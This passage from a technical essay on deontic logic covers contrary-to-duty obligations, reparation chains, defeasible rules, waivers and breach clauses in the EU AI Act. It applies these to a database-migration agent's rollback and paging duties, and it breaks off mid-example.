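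This also resolves van Eck's dilemma. A conditional obligation yields an unconditional one once its condition lies in the past, because nobody can change the past. The pragmatic oddity also disappears, because you can no longer keep the promise by the time you ought to apologise.

A missed deadline does not always end the original duty. Paying an invoice, for example, is a persistent obligation that continues after the due date, perhaps with a late fee added. The customer can pay both the invoice and the fee, so these duties do not conflict. The original duty and the one created by the breach conflict only if the party cannot perform both, and then the first has to end before the second begins.

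The other addition concerns duties unrelated to the breach. Prakken and Sergot describe someone who ought to go to a neighbour's birthday party and later pay taxes. If this person misses the party, none of the futures that were ideal beforehand are still possible, so the logic needs a new set of ideal futures. The basic definition doesn't ensure that the person pays taxes in those futures. Prakken and Sergot had earlier thought that temporal cases were unproblematic, but this example changed their minds.

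### Fences and gentle murders

The temporal answer fails when both duties apply at the same moment. Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, use another rule for holiday cottages: there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Both duties apply to an owner with a fence. The first has not lapsed, because the owner can still take the fence down.

James Forrester's example from 1984 is the best-known case of this type. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023) sets out the derivation. Suppose Smith murders Jones, so that he ought to murder him gently. A gentle murder is a murder, and in SDL an obligation extends to whatever its content logically implies. Smith therefore ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first rule. The same argument shows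 that an owner who must have a white fence must have a fence.

One could reject the principle that obligations extend to their logical consequences. There are independent reasons to do so, since the principle also implies that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. But Prakken and Sergot think rejecting it would give up too much, because someone told not to kill must be able to infer that killing by strangling is also wrong.

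Adding dates does not help with Forrester's case, because the murder and its gentleness happen at the same time. The resulting problem depends on whether the logic treats the present as settled. Van Eck's system does not, so Smith can still refrain at the moment of the killing, and his duty to kill gently remains conditional. The duty never becomes unconditional in time to guide him, because once the killing is in the past, it is too late to do it gently.

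In Rönnedal's temporal logic the present is settled, and this leads to a contradiction. He demonstrates it with a version of the dog example in which the ban on signs is conditional:

- There ought to be no dog, and if there is no dog there ought to be no sign. It follows that there ought to be no sign.
- If there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog now, so it follows that there ought to be a sign.

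Dividing time more finely would not solve this. An owner whose fence was standing at noon cannot change that, but still has a duty to have no fence at one minute past noon, as well as a duty to have a white fence.

### Letting one rule defeat another

With defeasible rules, a program can keep the record consistent by letting the second duty override the first. Once there is a fence, the rule about white fences defeats the rule against fences, and only the second duty remains. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) has a related requirement that any obligation derived from a rule be consistent with the known facts. In its version of Chisholm's case, a manager ought to review a budget, ought to submit it for approval if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she doesn't. If the known facts show that she has not reviewed it, the logic no longer derives the duty to review it.

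Prakken and Sergot object to overriding the first duty because the owner still has to pay the fine. They add a third rule to the cottage example, that a cottage by the sea may have a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence violates nothing, because the exception defeats the ban on fences. An inland owner with a white fence complies with the rule about colour but violates the ban. If the program treats the ban as defeated in both cases, it cannot distinguish an owner with an exemption from one who owes a fine, which is a serious loss for compliance checking. Defeasible rules are still a good way to represent exceptions, provided that the language handles breaches by some other means.

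In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues argue that the paradoxes have a simple solution in answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, the user writes rules and constraints, and a solver returns "answer sets", which are consistent sets of statements that satisfy them. Gupta and colleagues write an obligation as a constraint that rejects any answer set in which the required statement is missing. Because people break obligations, the researchers add a condition that switches the constraint off.

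In Chisholm's story, the constraint that Jones goes no longer applies if the program has established that he does not go. Before the facts are known, there are two possible answer sets. In one, Jones goes and tells his neighbours, and in the other he does neither. Adding the fact that he does not go leaves only the second. In the dog example, the solver's answer contains a dog and a warning sign. In Forrester's case, the solver accepts worlds with no killing and worlds with a gentle killing. None of these programs contains a contradiction, and each is only a few lines long.

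However, Gupta and colleagues intend an obligation to stop applying once someone violates it, so Prakken and Sergot's objection applies. In one version of the Chisholm encoding, the answer set includes the statement "ignore_obligation", which an auditor could take as a sign that Jones did something wrong. But Gupta and colleagues use the same device for the rule that you must not eat with your fingers unless someone serves you asparagus, and a guest who eats asparagus by hand breaks no rule. An auditor would need separate markers for breaches and exceptions.

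In their longest example, John has borrowed a friend's car and must return it by noon, but the constraint switches off for listed reasons such as illness. If he falls ill at eight and returns the car at two in the afternoon, the program has an answer set, which includes his failure to return it by noon. If he returns it at two for no reason, none of the rules supports the failure, and the program has no answer set. Here too, the only case that is certainly a breach makes the record inconsistent, as it does when the library rule is written as a fact.

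*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) also uses answer set programming, but with constraints that an answer set may break for a penalty. The solver then looks for the answer sets with the lowest penalty. This seems closer to what a compliance checker needs, because a broken duty still counts against the result.

### Breach clauses in the EU AI Act

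Obligations that arise from a breach are common in legislation. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, looked for them in the European Union's law on AI systems, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 16 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the systems comply with the Act. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think one of its systems on the market does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

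Lawniczak fits these articles to Chisholm's pattern by adding a sentence that is not in the Act, which says that a provider whose system complies must not take corrective action. In a footnote, Lawniczak accepts that "need not" may be a better reading. The contradiction in SDL depends on that prohibition. Without it, Chisholm's derivation yields only the pragmatic oddity that a provider ought to have a compliant system and also ought to correct it. Forrester's argument could still produce a contradiction if correcting a fault logically implies that there is a fault.

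Article 20 also has a different trigger from Chisholm's conditional. The duty depends on what the provider has reason to consider, which can differ from the facts. A provider with good evidence of a fault that turns out not to exist must act even though nobody has violated anything. If the system has a fault that the provider cannot detect, the provider is in breach of Article 16 but does not yet have a duty under Article 20.

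In other articles, one party's breach creates an obligation for another. Under Article 23, an importer that has sufficient reason to consider that a system does not comply must not place it on the market until it does. Under Article 36, if a notified body (an organisation that assesses whether AI systems conform to the Act) fails to meet its obligations, the national authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. SDL cannot express that the new obligation falls on a different party, because its operator O does not specify who has the obligation.

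Article 36 also requires the authority to investigate without delay if it has sufficient reason to consider that a notified body "no longer" meets the requirements. Lawniczak points out that, read strictly, the Act requires the body to meet them only before its designation. On that reading, a body that later falls short has not violated the requirement, and the duty to investigate is an ordinary obligation. If the body instead has a maintenance obligation to meet the requirements for as long as it is designated, the duty to investigate is contrary-to-duty. An encoder has to choose between these readings before writing any formula.

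Lawniczak encoded some of these articles in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. SDL was sufficient for the banned practices in Article 5, but Lawniczak used Carmo and Jones's logic for the breach clauses. One example combines Articles 16 and 20, under which the provider of a high-risk system that does not comply must inform the authorities. The software confirmed that the rules were consistent and proved that this duty followed from them. It also found a counterexample to the claim that the provider must kill everyone. This is a useful test because a contradiction in SDL would have made even that obligatory.

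Adding agents was harder. Lawniczak tried a temporal logic with an operator for "the agent sees to it that", but the software could not find a model to confirm that the encoding was consistent. The more flexible of two ways to add agents to Carmo and Jones's logic had trouble with breach clauses. The other handled them, but the software found only models with at most two possible worlds.

### The rollback clause

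Clauses 3 and 4 of the database example are temporal cases, and neither needs a ranking of worlds. Under clause 3, the duty to roll back begins only after the hour allowed for the migration has passed, when the agent can no longer finish the migration on time. If the duty to finish is non-persistent, it has lapsed by then, and the agent only has to roll back. Clause 4 works the same way after the ten minutes allowed for the rollback have passed.

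The example about the party and the taxes does apply here, though. From 15:00 the agent can no longer meet all its duties, but the duty to keep a backup has to remain in force because the rollback depends on it. In a language where each obligation lasts until a specific event ends it, the backup duty continues without any special provision. In a logic that selects a new set of ideal futures after each breach, the designer has to make sure that the agent keeps the backup in all of them.

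A small change would produce a case like Forrester's. Suppose the agent must not write to the old database during the copy, but if it does write, it must log the change in the same operation, so both duties apply to a single step. A checker can handle this by comparing each obligation with the state separately. It would report that a logged write violates the ban on writing and complies with the duty to log. It avoids the contradiction because it never infers a duty to write from a duty to write with a log entry. For the same reason, it will not infer that a ban on writing also forbids deleting a row, so whoever describes the states has to record that every deletion is a write.

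## Chains of reparation

Suppose one customer pays an invoice late, with the interest that the contract requires, and another never pays. Both have violated the duty to pay on time, but a business would not usually treat them alike. A compliance checker can distinguish them only if it has a rule that paying the interest makes up for paying late. Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced the operator ⊗ to express such rules. The expression OA ⊗ OB means that A is obligatory, and that if the party violates this obligation, B becomes obligatory and doing B repairs the breach. The obligation to do B can have its own reparation, as in OA ⊗ OB ⊗ OC, and a chain can be any length.

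Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, uses the example of a town where nobody may park downtown at weekends and anyone who does must pay a fine:

- weekend ⇒ O ¬park ⊗ O fine

A chain resembles a list of options joined by "or", because a party that performs any one link avoids an unrepaired breach. The difference is that the order matters, since each link applies only after the party has failed at all the earlier ones. Some equivalences follow from this reading:

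- OA ⊗ O¬A is a norm that everyone satisfies, because the reparation for not doing A is not doing A.
- OA ⊗ O⊥, where ⊥ is something impossible, is equivalent to OA. A reparation that nobody can perform adds nothing.
- OA ⊗ OB ⊗ OA is equivalent to OA ⊗ OB, because by the time the chain returns to A, the party has already failed to do it.

The last equivalence can cause problems for a drafter who wants to allow a second attempt. If a chain requires a courier to deliver, then to apologise, then to deliver, the program will remove the second delivery as a repeat. To keep both deliveries, the drafter has to include the deadlines in the wording, as in "deliver by Friday" and "deliver by Monday".

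### Reparations, penalties and sanctions

Not every duty that follows a breach is a reparation, as the example of the employee who must report breaking a safety rule showed. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (Lam and Hashmi, 2017) uses a sample contract in which a supplier must replace goods damaged in delivery within three working days of the purchaser's notification. A supplier that fails to do so must refund the purchaser and pay a penalty of $1,000. The refund is a reparation in the ordinary sense, because the purchaser gets back the price of the damaged goods. The penalty is fixed in advance and may be more or less than the purchaser's loss. "Sanction" is a broader term for an adverse consequence of a breach, which need not be a duty of the party in breach. For example, a regulator that withdraws the supplier's licence imposes a sanction without requiring the supplier to do anything.

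*Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) calls reparations "compensatory obligations" and defines them as only one class of contrary-to-duty obligations.

A reparation also needs a more precise trigger than the usual template for contrary-to-duty obligations provides. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* shows this with a fictional privacy act. The act forbids organisations to collect personal information without a court order, but an organisation that collects it illegally has a defence if it destroys the information before accessing it. Let A be the collection and B the destruction. Under the template, the rule on destruction would be A → OB, which would also require an organisation with a court order to destroy what it had collected. The rule should be (O¬A ∧ A) → OB, which applies only if the prohibition was in force when the organisation collected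 the information.

The choice of trigger matters most when norms conflict. Suppose a doctor has promised to attend a meeting and must apologise if absent, but a stronger rule requires the doctor to treat an emergency at the same time. The doctor treats the patient and misses the meeting. If failing to do what one link requires is enough to trigger the next, the doctor owes an apology. If the trigger must be a violation, the doctor owes nothing, because the emergency rule displaced the duty to attend. Governatori and colleagues give axioms for both readings. Requiring a violation seems the better default for compliance checking, since otherwise a party could owe compensation for obeying the stronger rule. A drafter who wants the apology anyway can add it as a separate duty.

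### Merging norms into a chain

Contracts and statutes often put a duty in one clause and the consequence of breaching it in another. Governatori and Rotolo's logic has a rule for combining them. In its simplest form, with Γ and Δ for sets of conditions, it is:

- from Γ ⇒ OA and Δ, ¬A ⇒ OB, derive Γ, Δ ⇒ OA ⊗ OB

The invoice used to illustrate PCL is a good test, with payment terms from Lam and Hashmi's contract. The customer must pay within 7 days, after which the supplier charges 5% interest. If the customer has still not paid after another 15 days, the supplier adds a further 1.5%, which makes 6.5%. As separate norms, these terms are:

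1. invoice ⇒ O pay-in-7-days
2. invoice, ¬pay-in-7-days ⇒ O pay-with-5%
3. invoice, ¬pay-in-7-days, ¬pay-with-5% ⇒ O pay-with-6.5%

Norm 2 has the failure of norm 1 among its conditions, so the program can merge them:

- invoice ⇒ O pay-in-7-days ⊗ O pay-with-5%

Norm 3 applies when the customer has failed at both links of this chain, so a second merger gives:

- invoice ⇒ O pay-in-7-days ⊗ O pay-with-5% ⊗ O pay-with-6.5%

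The program can now drop every norm that another norm subsumes, which leaves only the three-link chain. One norm subsumes another if it includes everything that the other requires, under the same conditions. The three-link chain subsumes norm 1 and the two-link chain, because each is the beginning of the longer chain. It also subsumes norms 2 and 3, because each states what the customer owes after failing at the earlier links.

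The conditions have to match exactly. If norm 2 applied only to business customers, the merged chain would also apply only to them, so it would not subsume norm 1. The program should keep norm 1 in this case, because without it private customers would have no duty to pay.

The program also has to finish merging norms before it drops redundant ones. Suppose customers with export orders must pay within 7 days or return the goods. Norm 3 can merge with this chain too, because its conditions include the failure to pay within 7 days. The merged norm requires export customers to pay with 6.5% interest if they have not paid with 5%. If the program had already dropped norm 3 as redundant, it could not derive this norm.

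A breach can have several reparations. If another clause requires late payers to provide a deposit, merging produces a second chain, in which the deposit follows the duty to pay within 7 days. A late payer then owes both the interest and the deposit. Alternative reparations are harder to express because the links cannot contain "or". Governatori and Rotolo use the example of John, who eats a cake meant for his mother's guests and has to either buy another or apologise. They write two chains with the reparations in opposite orders, so that performing either one satisfies both chains. If one clause requires late payers to return the goods and another forbids it, neither counts as a reparation, and a further rule reduces the chain to the original duty to pay.

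All this raises the question of what ⊗ adds to the separate norms. Lang translates the three-link chain OA ⊗ OB ⊗ OC into ordinary deontic logic as:

- OA ∧ (¬A → OB) ∧ (¬A ∧ ¬B → OC)

Lang proved, for a version of the logic close to the 2016 one, that a chain used as a premise generates the same obligations as its translation into separate norms. A customer therefore has the same duties whether a program uses the merged chain or the separate norms. But the two classify late payment with interest differently. Under the separate norms, a customer who pays this way has violated norm 1 and complied with norm 2, with no link between the violation and the payment, whereas under the chain the customer has repaired the violation.

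The rules for reasoning about chains are less settled. Lang notes that the literature contains many systems, with no agreement on which is best. In the system Lang studied, for example, OA ⊗ O¬A generates the same obligations as OA ⊗ O¬A ⊗ OB, because nobody can reach the third link. Yet the longer chain cannot be proved from the shorter one.

### From LegalRuleML to a chain

A drafter can also link a duty to its reparation explicitly, using separate elements defined in OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0*. A prescriptive statement contains the duty, a penalty statement contains what follows a breach, and a reparation statement links the two. The penalty statement can contain a "suborder list", in which each item takes effect only if the party has violated all the items before it. The list may end with a permission, but an item placed after a permission would never take effect,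 because nobody can violate a permission.

Lam and Hashmi wrote a program that turns these elements into rules for a reasoning engine. For the invoice, the prescriptive statement contains the duty to pay within 7 days, and the penalty statement lists payment with 5% interest, then payment with 6.5% interest. The program follows the connection between the two statements and appends the penalty list to the duty, which gives the same three-link chain as merging. It can also expand a chain into separate rules by making the violation of each link a condition of the next.

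The names of the links are only labels, however, so a program cannot infer from "pay with 5% interest" that the customer has 15 days to do so. If the drafter leaves out that deadline, the customer can never violate the second link, and the higher rate never applies. The contract sets no deadline for the third link, so a customer who never pays remains indefinitely in a state where the breach is neither repaired nor beyond repair. A drafter who wants a final verdict needs to add a last date for payment.

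LegalRuleML also defines reparation loosely. OASIS defines a penalty statement as a statement of a sanction, such as "a punishment or a correction", and a reparation as the link between a penalty and a duty, so a reparation does not have to make up for anything. Lam and Hashmi's program nevertheless converts every penalty linked to a duty into an element of a ⊗ chain, where performing the penalty repairs the breach.

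### Whether a reparation turns a duty into a price

Governatori and Rotolo grade a situation against each norm. The situation is ideal if the party has not violated the primary obligation, sub-ideal if the party has violated it but performed a reparation, and non-ideal if the party has violated both it and every reparation. A situation with several norms gets the worst of its grades, so a single unrepaired breach makes it non-ideal. A trace in which the party has repaired every violation is weakly compliant. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* describes a repaired breach as still legal but less than ideal.

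The main objection to chains of reparation is that they make a duty optional for anyone willing to accept the sanction. If drivers who park downtown and pay the fine end up in a legal situation, the fine looks much like a parking fee, and a driver with enough money could choose to pay it every weekend. Governatori and Rotolo themselves suggest that a person subject to such a norm can read it as "do x or you will be sanctioned", and so logically has two options.

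The objection also has a formal version. In the standard account of permission, something is permitted if it happens in at least one acceptable world. A world in which a driver parks and pays the fine is acceptable, so parking is permitted. But then the driver has not violated anything, and the fine has nothing to repair. Governatori and colleagues avoid this by holding that an obligation exists because a norm generates it, not because its content holds in every acceptable world. The ban on parking therefore remains in force, and a program can report the violation even though the driver paid the fine.

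The usual reply to the objection is that there are degrees of compliance. A chain always ranks obeying the ban above paying the fine, whereas a car park operator has no preference between customers who pay for an hour and customers who stay away. Prakken and Sergot found that standard deontic logic lacks this ranking of non-ideal situations, and *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) makes the same case for it.

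The privacy act provides a better test, because one of its rules depends on whether an action was permitted. It forbids organisations to collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information without looking at it. This repairs the illegal collection of personal information, but the organisation never had permission to collect it. The ban on collecting medical information therefore applied, and no reparation is available for violating it. If the act instead allowed organisations to collect personal information on condition that they destroyed it, the organisation would have been permitted to collect both kinds.

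This is a good answer to the claim that the logic cannot distinguish a reparation from a price, but people who use the logic may still ignore the distinction. A company that counts weakly compliant runs as passes, and never checks how many there are, is in effect treating the reparation as a price. The 2006 logic has a similar gap. Given only the chain OA ⊗ OB, its definition of what a party ought to do returns two acceptable outcomes, doing A and doing B without A. Governatori and Rotolo recognise that the definition does not rank them, and suggest a numerical degree of violation as future work. Until a designer adds a ranking, a planning program that picks the cheapest acceptable outcome will violate the duty to do A whenever B costs less.

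Reparations should normally be non-preemptive obligations, so that they cannot be fulfilled in advance. If the reparation were preemptive, a driver could pay the fine on Friday and park illegally on Saturday with the breach already repaired, which is almost the same as paying for parking.

For an invoice, treating the reparation as a price does little harm, since a supplier may be quite content to receive 5% interest for a short delay. It is much less acceptable for a harm that nobody can repair. Governatori and Rotolo observe that the law usually expresses the duty not to kill as a norm with a sanction. As a chain, this might be:

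- O ¬kill ⊗ O serve-sentence

A murderer who serves the whole sentence is then in a sub-ideal situation, and the trace is weakly compliant if it contains no other breach. But serving a sentence does not make up for a death. Adding more grades of compliance would not solve this, because the mistake is classifying the breach as repaired at all.

The merging rule produces such chains automatically. Governatori and Rotolo derive O ¬kill ⊗ O kill-gently for Forrester's example, in which Smith ought to kill gently if he kills, and O go ⊗ O ¬tell for Chisholm's. These chains avoid the contradictions of standard deontic logic and correctly give the duty that follows each breach. But they also imply that Smith makes up for a murder by committing it gently, and that Jones makes up for not helping his neighbours by not telling them he is coming.

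This happens because the merging rule depends only on the form of the norms. Under this rule, any duty that depends on the failure of another duty counts as a reparation, and Governatori and Rotolo argue that two such norms must always lead to a single one. The narrower definition of compensatory obligations from 2016 is better for compliance checking. Under it, a drafter would merge two norms only if performing the second makes up for breaking the first. The murderer's sentence would then be a separate duty that follows the killing, and the trace would remain non-compliant even after the murderer had served it. Lang's result indicates that keeping the norms separate does not lose any duties. Deciding which norms to merge is a legal or moral judgement, so a program cannot make it from the form of the norms alone.

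### Clauses 2 to 4 of the database example

Let "done" have the same meaning as in the earlier rules for clause 2, and let "restored" mean that the agent rolls the database back and "paged" that it pages the engineer. Clause 4 contains two duties, to page the engineer and to write nothing further. A link cannot contain "and", so the clauses need two chains:

- start ⇒ O done ⊗ O restored ⊗ O paged
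- start ⇒ O done ⊗ O restored ⊗ O ¬write

Each link also needs a type and a period in which it applies:

| Link | Type of obligation | In force |
|---|---|---|
| done | achievement, non-preemptive, non-persistent | for 60 minutes from the start |
| restored | achievement, non-preemptive, non-persistent | for the next 10 minutes |
| paged | punctual | at the step after the rollback deadline |
| ¬write | maintenance | from that step until the engineer takes over |

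The clauses do not state when the ban on writing ends, so the table adds an end point. The rollback has to be non-preemptive so that rolling back before a failure does not repair it. For example, an agent might make a false start, roll back at 14:25, begin again and still be copying at 15:00.

In the run where the agent misses the 15:00 deadline and restores the old database at 15:07, the agent violates the first link of the chain but performs the second. The run is therefore weakly compliant, provided that the agent also kept the backup. In the run where the agent deletes the backup at 14:30 but finishes on time, it satisfies both chains perfectly, but the run is non-compliant because deleting the backup violates clause 1, which has no reparation.

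The duty to finish the migration has to end at its deadline because a persistent duty would clash with the rollback. A program might not detect the clash, because "done" and "restored" are separate statements that the agent could make true at different times. For example, the agent could finish the migration and report on it at 15:04, then undo it at 15:09. This would discharge both duties, but leave the company with its old database and a report that the migration was complete. Or the agent could roll back at 15:07 and immediately start copying again, before anyone found out why the first attempt failed. If the company wants the database to stay rolled back, no run can satisfy both duties.

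A similar clash would occur at the next link if the duty to roll back were persistent. From 15:10 the agent would have to write to the database to restore it, but clause 4 forbids the agent to write anything.

It is doubtful whether clause 4 belongs in the chain at all. A rollback makes up for a failed migration reasonably well, since customers have a working database again. A page to the engineer does not restore anything. With the three-link chains, an agent that leaves the database half-migrated but pages the engineer and stops writing has a weakly compliant run, which is probably not what the company intended. A more accurate version ends the chain at the rollback:

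- start ⇒ O done ⊗ O restored
- violation of O restored ⇒ O paged
- violation of O restored ⇒ O ¬write

The agent's duties are the same as before, but a run with a failed rollback is now non-compliant whatever the agent does next. The company must make sure its software does not merge these rules back into a single chain.

Suppose the agent does not page the engineer either. Both versions then classify the run as non-compliant, and neither creates any further duty. The duties to finish and to roll back have lapsed, and the duty to page applied only to a single step. Only the ban on writing and the duty to keep a backup remain, although the database is broken and nobody knows. Adding another link would only postpone the problem. A simpler solution is to replace the punctual duty to page with a persistent achievement obligation with a one-minute deadline. An agent that misses this deadline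 still has to page the engineer.

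## Exceptions, permissions and waivers

An exception stops an obligation from arising in certain cases, so a party that relies on it has committed no breach and has nothing to repair. For example, the Australian consumer code for telecommunications forbids a supplier to close a complaint unless the consumer consents or the supplier has complied with one of three other clauses. The ban needs only one condition, that there is a complaint, and each of the four exceptions can be a rule of its own. If the regulator later adds a fifth exception, the drafter can add a rule without changing the others. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) count a rule as faulty if its conditions include the exceptions.

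This works only in a logic where one rule can override another. Defeasible deontic logic, which PCL uses, combines such rules with operators for obligation and permission.

### Rules, priorities and defeaters

A rule has a label, a set of conditions, an arrow and a conclusion. The main forms are:

- r: a, b ⇒ O c (if a and b hold, c is obligatory, unless a conflicting rule prevents this)
- r: a, b ⇒ P c (if a and b hold, c is permitted, with the same proviso)
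- r: a, b ⤳ no O c (if a and b hold, the program may not conclude that c is obligatory)

The last form, a defeater, can block a conclusion but never support one, so a defeater against a duty to pay can block that duty but does not forbid payment.

The superiority relation is a list of pairs such as r2 > r1, which means that r2 prevails if both rules apply. It matters only between rules with opposite conclusions, and it must not contain a cycle. The drafter has to supply it, often by applying legal principles such as the priority of a specific law over a general one.

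If two rules conflict and neither is stronger, the program draws neither conclusion. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a park that vehicles must not enter, but must enter in an emergency. Without a priority between the rules, an ambulance driver has no duty to enter and no duty to stay out. This prevents contradictions, but a drafter who forgets a priority can remove a duty without noticing, and the checker will then report no violation whether or not the driver enters.

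### The proof procedure

The PCL literature has an example of a bank whose accounts must keep a positive balance. A manager's approval makes up for an overdrawn account, and VIP accounts are exempt. In simplified notation:

- r1: account ⇒ O positive ⊗ O approved
- r2: account, vip ⇒ P ¬positive
- r2 > r1

To prove that something is obligatory, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It finds an applicable rule for the obligation, which is a rule whose conditions all hold.
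2. It lists every rule for the opposite, including permissions and defeaters.
3. It deals with each rule on the list. It can discard a rule by showing that one of the rule's conditions fails, or defeat it by finding a stronger applicable rule on the side of the obligation.

If any rule on the list survives, the program does not derive the obligation. To use a later link of a ⊗ chain, the program must also prove that every earlier link is obligatory and that the party has violated it.

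Suppose an ordinary account is $50 overdrawn. Rule r1 applies, and r2 is the only rule for the opposite conclusion. The account is not VIP, so the program discards r2 and concludes that a positive balance is obligatory. The negative balance does not count against this conclusion, because the list in step 2 contains only rules. It does violate the obligation, which brings the second link into force. No rule opposes the duty to obtain approval, so the program derives that duty too. If the manager approves, the trace is weakly compliant.

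If a VIP account is $50 overdrawn, both rules apply. The program can neither discard r2 nor find a stronger rule, so it does not derive the duty to keep a positive balance. It does not derive the second link either, because that requires a violation of the first obligation. The VIP account needs no approval, and the trace contains no violation. Prakken and Sergot wanted the same distinction between a cottage owner with an exemption and one who owes a fine.

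Exceptions can have exceptions. In Lam and Hashmi's sample contract, special orders get no discount, premium customers get a discount even on special orders, and goods in a promotion get no discount. The promotion rule overrides the premium rule, which overrides the special-order rule, so a premium customer who places a special order gets the discount unless the product is in a promotion.

A program can defeat an opposing rule with a different rule from the one it started from. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* uses the platypus as an example. It is a monotreme and has fur, which are reasons to call it a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are reasons not to. The monotreme rule is stronger than the egg rule, and the fur rule is stronger than the bill rule. Neither rule for "mammal" defeats both opposing rules, but together they do, so the program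 concludes that the platypus is a mammal.

### How a defeater ends an obligation

In temporal versions of the logic, an obligation continues from one instant to the next unless something ends it. To prove that a customer owes payment on day 21, the program can show that the customer owed it on day 20 and that no applicable rule ended the obligation in between. The wavy-arrow rule in the earlier invoice example is a defeater, so payment on day 20 blocks this proof.

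A drafter can end a non-persistent obligation at its deadline in the same way. For the wedding cake, the rules might be:

- order at t ⇒ OBL deliver from t onwards
- OBL deliver at t, and deliver at t ⤳ no OBL deliver from t + 1
- wedding at t ⤳ no OBL deliver from t + 1

An ordinary rule obliging the baker not to deliver would also end the duty to deliver, but the baker would then commit a breach by sending a second cake.

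### Absence of a prohibition and explicit permission

Something is weakly permitted if the program can establish that no prohibition on it holds. It is strongly permitted if a rule explicitly permits it and the program can derive that permission. In the park example with no priority between the rules, entering and staying out are both weakly permitted, although nobody decided to permit either.

An explicit permission that works as an exception should be a permission rule or a defeater. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights that does not apply where there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. If the drafter writes the exception as an obligation stronger than the ban, every driver who reaches the sign has to make a U-turn.

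The difference between weak and strong permission matters when one norm depends on another. The fictional privacy act described earlier forbids organisations to collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information. Suppose the drafter writes a rule that a court order permits collecting personal information, but forgets to make it stronger than the ban on collecting it. The rule and the ban then block each other. Collecting personal information is weakly permitted because the ban is blocked, but the program derives no explicit permission because the rule is blocked too. An organisation with a court order can therefore collect personal information without a breach, but is still forbidden to collect medical information.

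A duty to collect personal information would not satisfy a condition that requires an explicit permission, because in this logic an obligation implies only a weak permission. The drafter has to add an explicit permission or let weak permissions satisfy such conditions, which Governatori and colleagues allow as a variant. The variant would treat any gap in the rules as a permission, which seems unwise in a privacy law.

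If a legislature later adds a general prohibition, a weak permission disappears, but an explicit permission continues to block the prohibition unless someone declares the prohibition stronger.

### Waivers

A waiver releases a party from a duty already in force. Before the waiver, the party can still violate the duty. Suppose the bank waives the positive-balance rule for one ordinary customer on 10 March. If the account is overdrawn on 5 March, the customer has violated the rule, but a negative balance on 15 March is not a violation. An account that has had VIP status since it opened never comes under the duty.

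Kaewsawee et al. (2026), in *PolicyKG*, note that standard deontic logic handles waiver clauses awkwardly and that defeasible deontic logic is the established response. The bank's waiver needs only a defeater:

- OBL positive at t, and waive at t ⤳ no OBL positive from t + 1

A rule that waives an obligation can have the same form as one that ends it after performance. A checker should therefore record what ended each obligation, so that an auditor can tell whether the party fulfilled it or someone waived it. AgenticRei, a policy language for AI agents, has a separate construct for waivers, called a dispensation.

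Some waivers are meant to apply retroactively. In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo study a similar question about whole norms. Abrogation usually removes a norm from then on but leaves its earlier effects in place, whereas annulment removes the norm and all its effects, including earlier ones. To represent both, they use two timelines. One records the successive versions of the legal system, and the other records when each norm is in force according to a given version.

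Their example is a hypothetical tax law under which people with incomes above $100,000 pay a top rate of 50%. On 15 February the legislature reduces the rate to 30%. An employee who files a return on 20 January pays 50%, and one who files after 15 February pays 30%, for the same income in the same year. Both answers are correct for the version of the law the program uses. A checker can treat a retroactive waiver in the same way, so that a breach exists in the version of the record from before the waiver but not in the version after it.

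### The claim of linear time

Maher proved that a program can compute all the conclusions of a set of defeasible rules in time proportional to the size of the set. Governatori and colleagues extended this result to obligations, permissions and ⊗ chains. They define size as the number of rules plus the number of times statements occur in them. Their algorithm settles one statement at a time and simplifies the rules that contain it. Each simplification removes occurrences of a statement, so the total work cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the number of occurrences. By contrast, the corresponding problem in default logic, another way to reason with exceptions, is co-NP-hard even for simple rules, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

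The result applies to rules without variables. A real bank's version of r1 would cover any account x, and Maher treats such a rule as shorthand for one copy per account. A million copies for a million accounts is manageable, but rules with variables that appear only in their conditions are more of a problem. In *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning*, Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues (2020) calculate that with 100,000 names in the data and three such variables, proving that a single conclusion fails can mean checking 10¹⁵ copies. They also prove that the general problem with variables is EXPTIME-complete, so the time can grow exponentially. Their variant of the logic avoids these proofs of failure, and they ran it on up to a billion facts in a case study of drug safety reports.

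The measure of size also leaves out the superiority relation, which can contain many more pairs than there are rules. The result covers only the conclusions from one set of facts, so checking a process model means repeating the calculation for the states of every trace the model allows.

Even a fast program may fail to reach an answer when exceptions depend on each other. Suppose a contract obliges the customer to pay and the supplier to deliver, with two exceptions that take priority over these duties: the customer may withhold payment if the supplier may withhold delivery, and the supplier may withhold delivery if the customer may withhold payment. To derive the duty to pay, the program must discard the customer's exception. To do that it must discard the supplier's exception, which requires it to discard the customer's first. It therefore can't prove that the duty to pay exists or that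 it doesn't, and the same is true of the duty to deliver. A checker that reports only violations of proven obligations would report nothing if neither party performed.

### The engineer's clause

Under clause 5 of the database example, the engineer "may" extend the deadline or waive the report. Here "may" grants both permission and the power to change what the agent owes, and the rules have to state the effect of using that power.

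Suppose the agent starts at minute t and the engineer grants x more minutes at minute u. In the style of the rules for clause 2, and with the further condition that u is no later than t + 60, an extension becomes:

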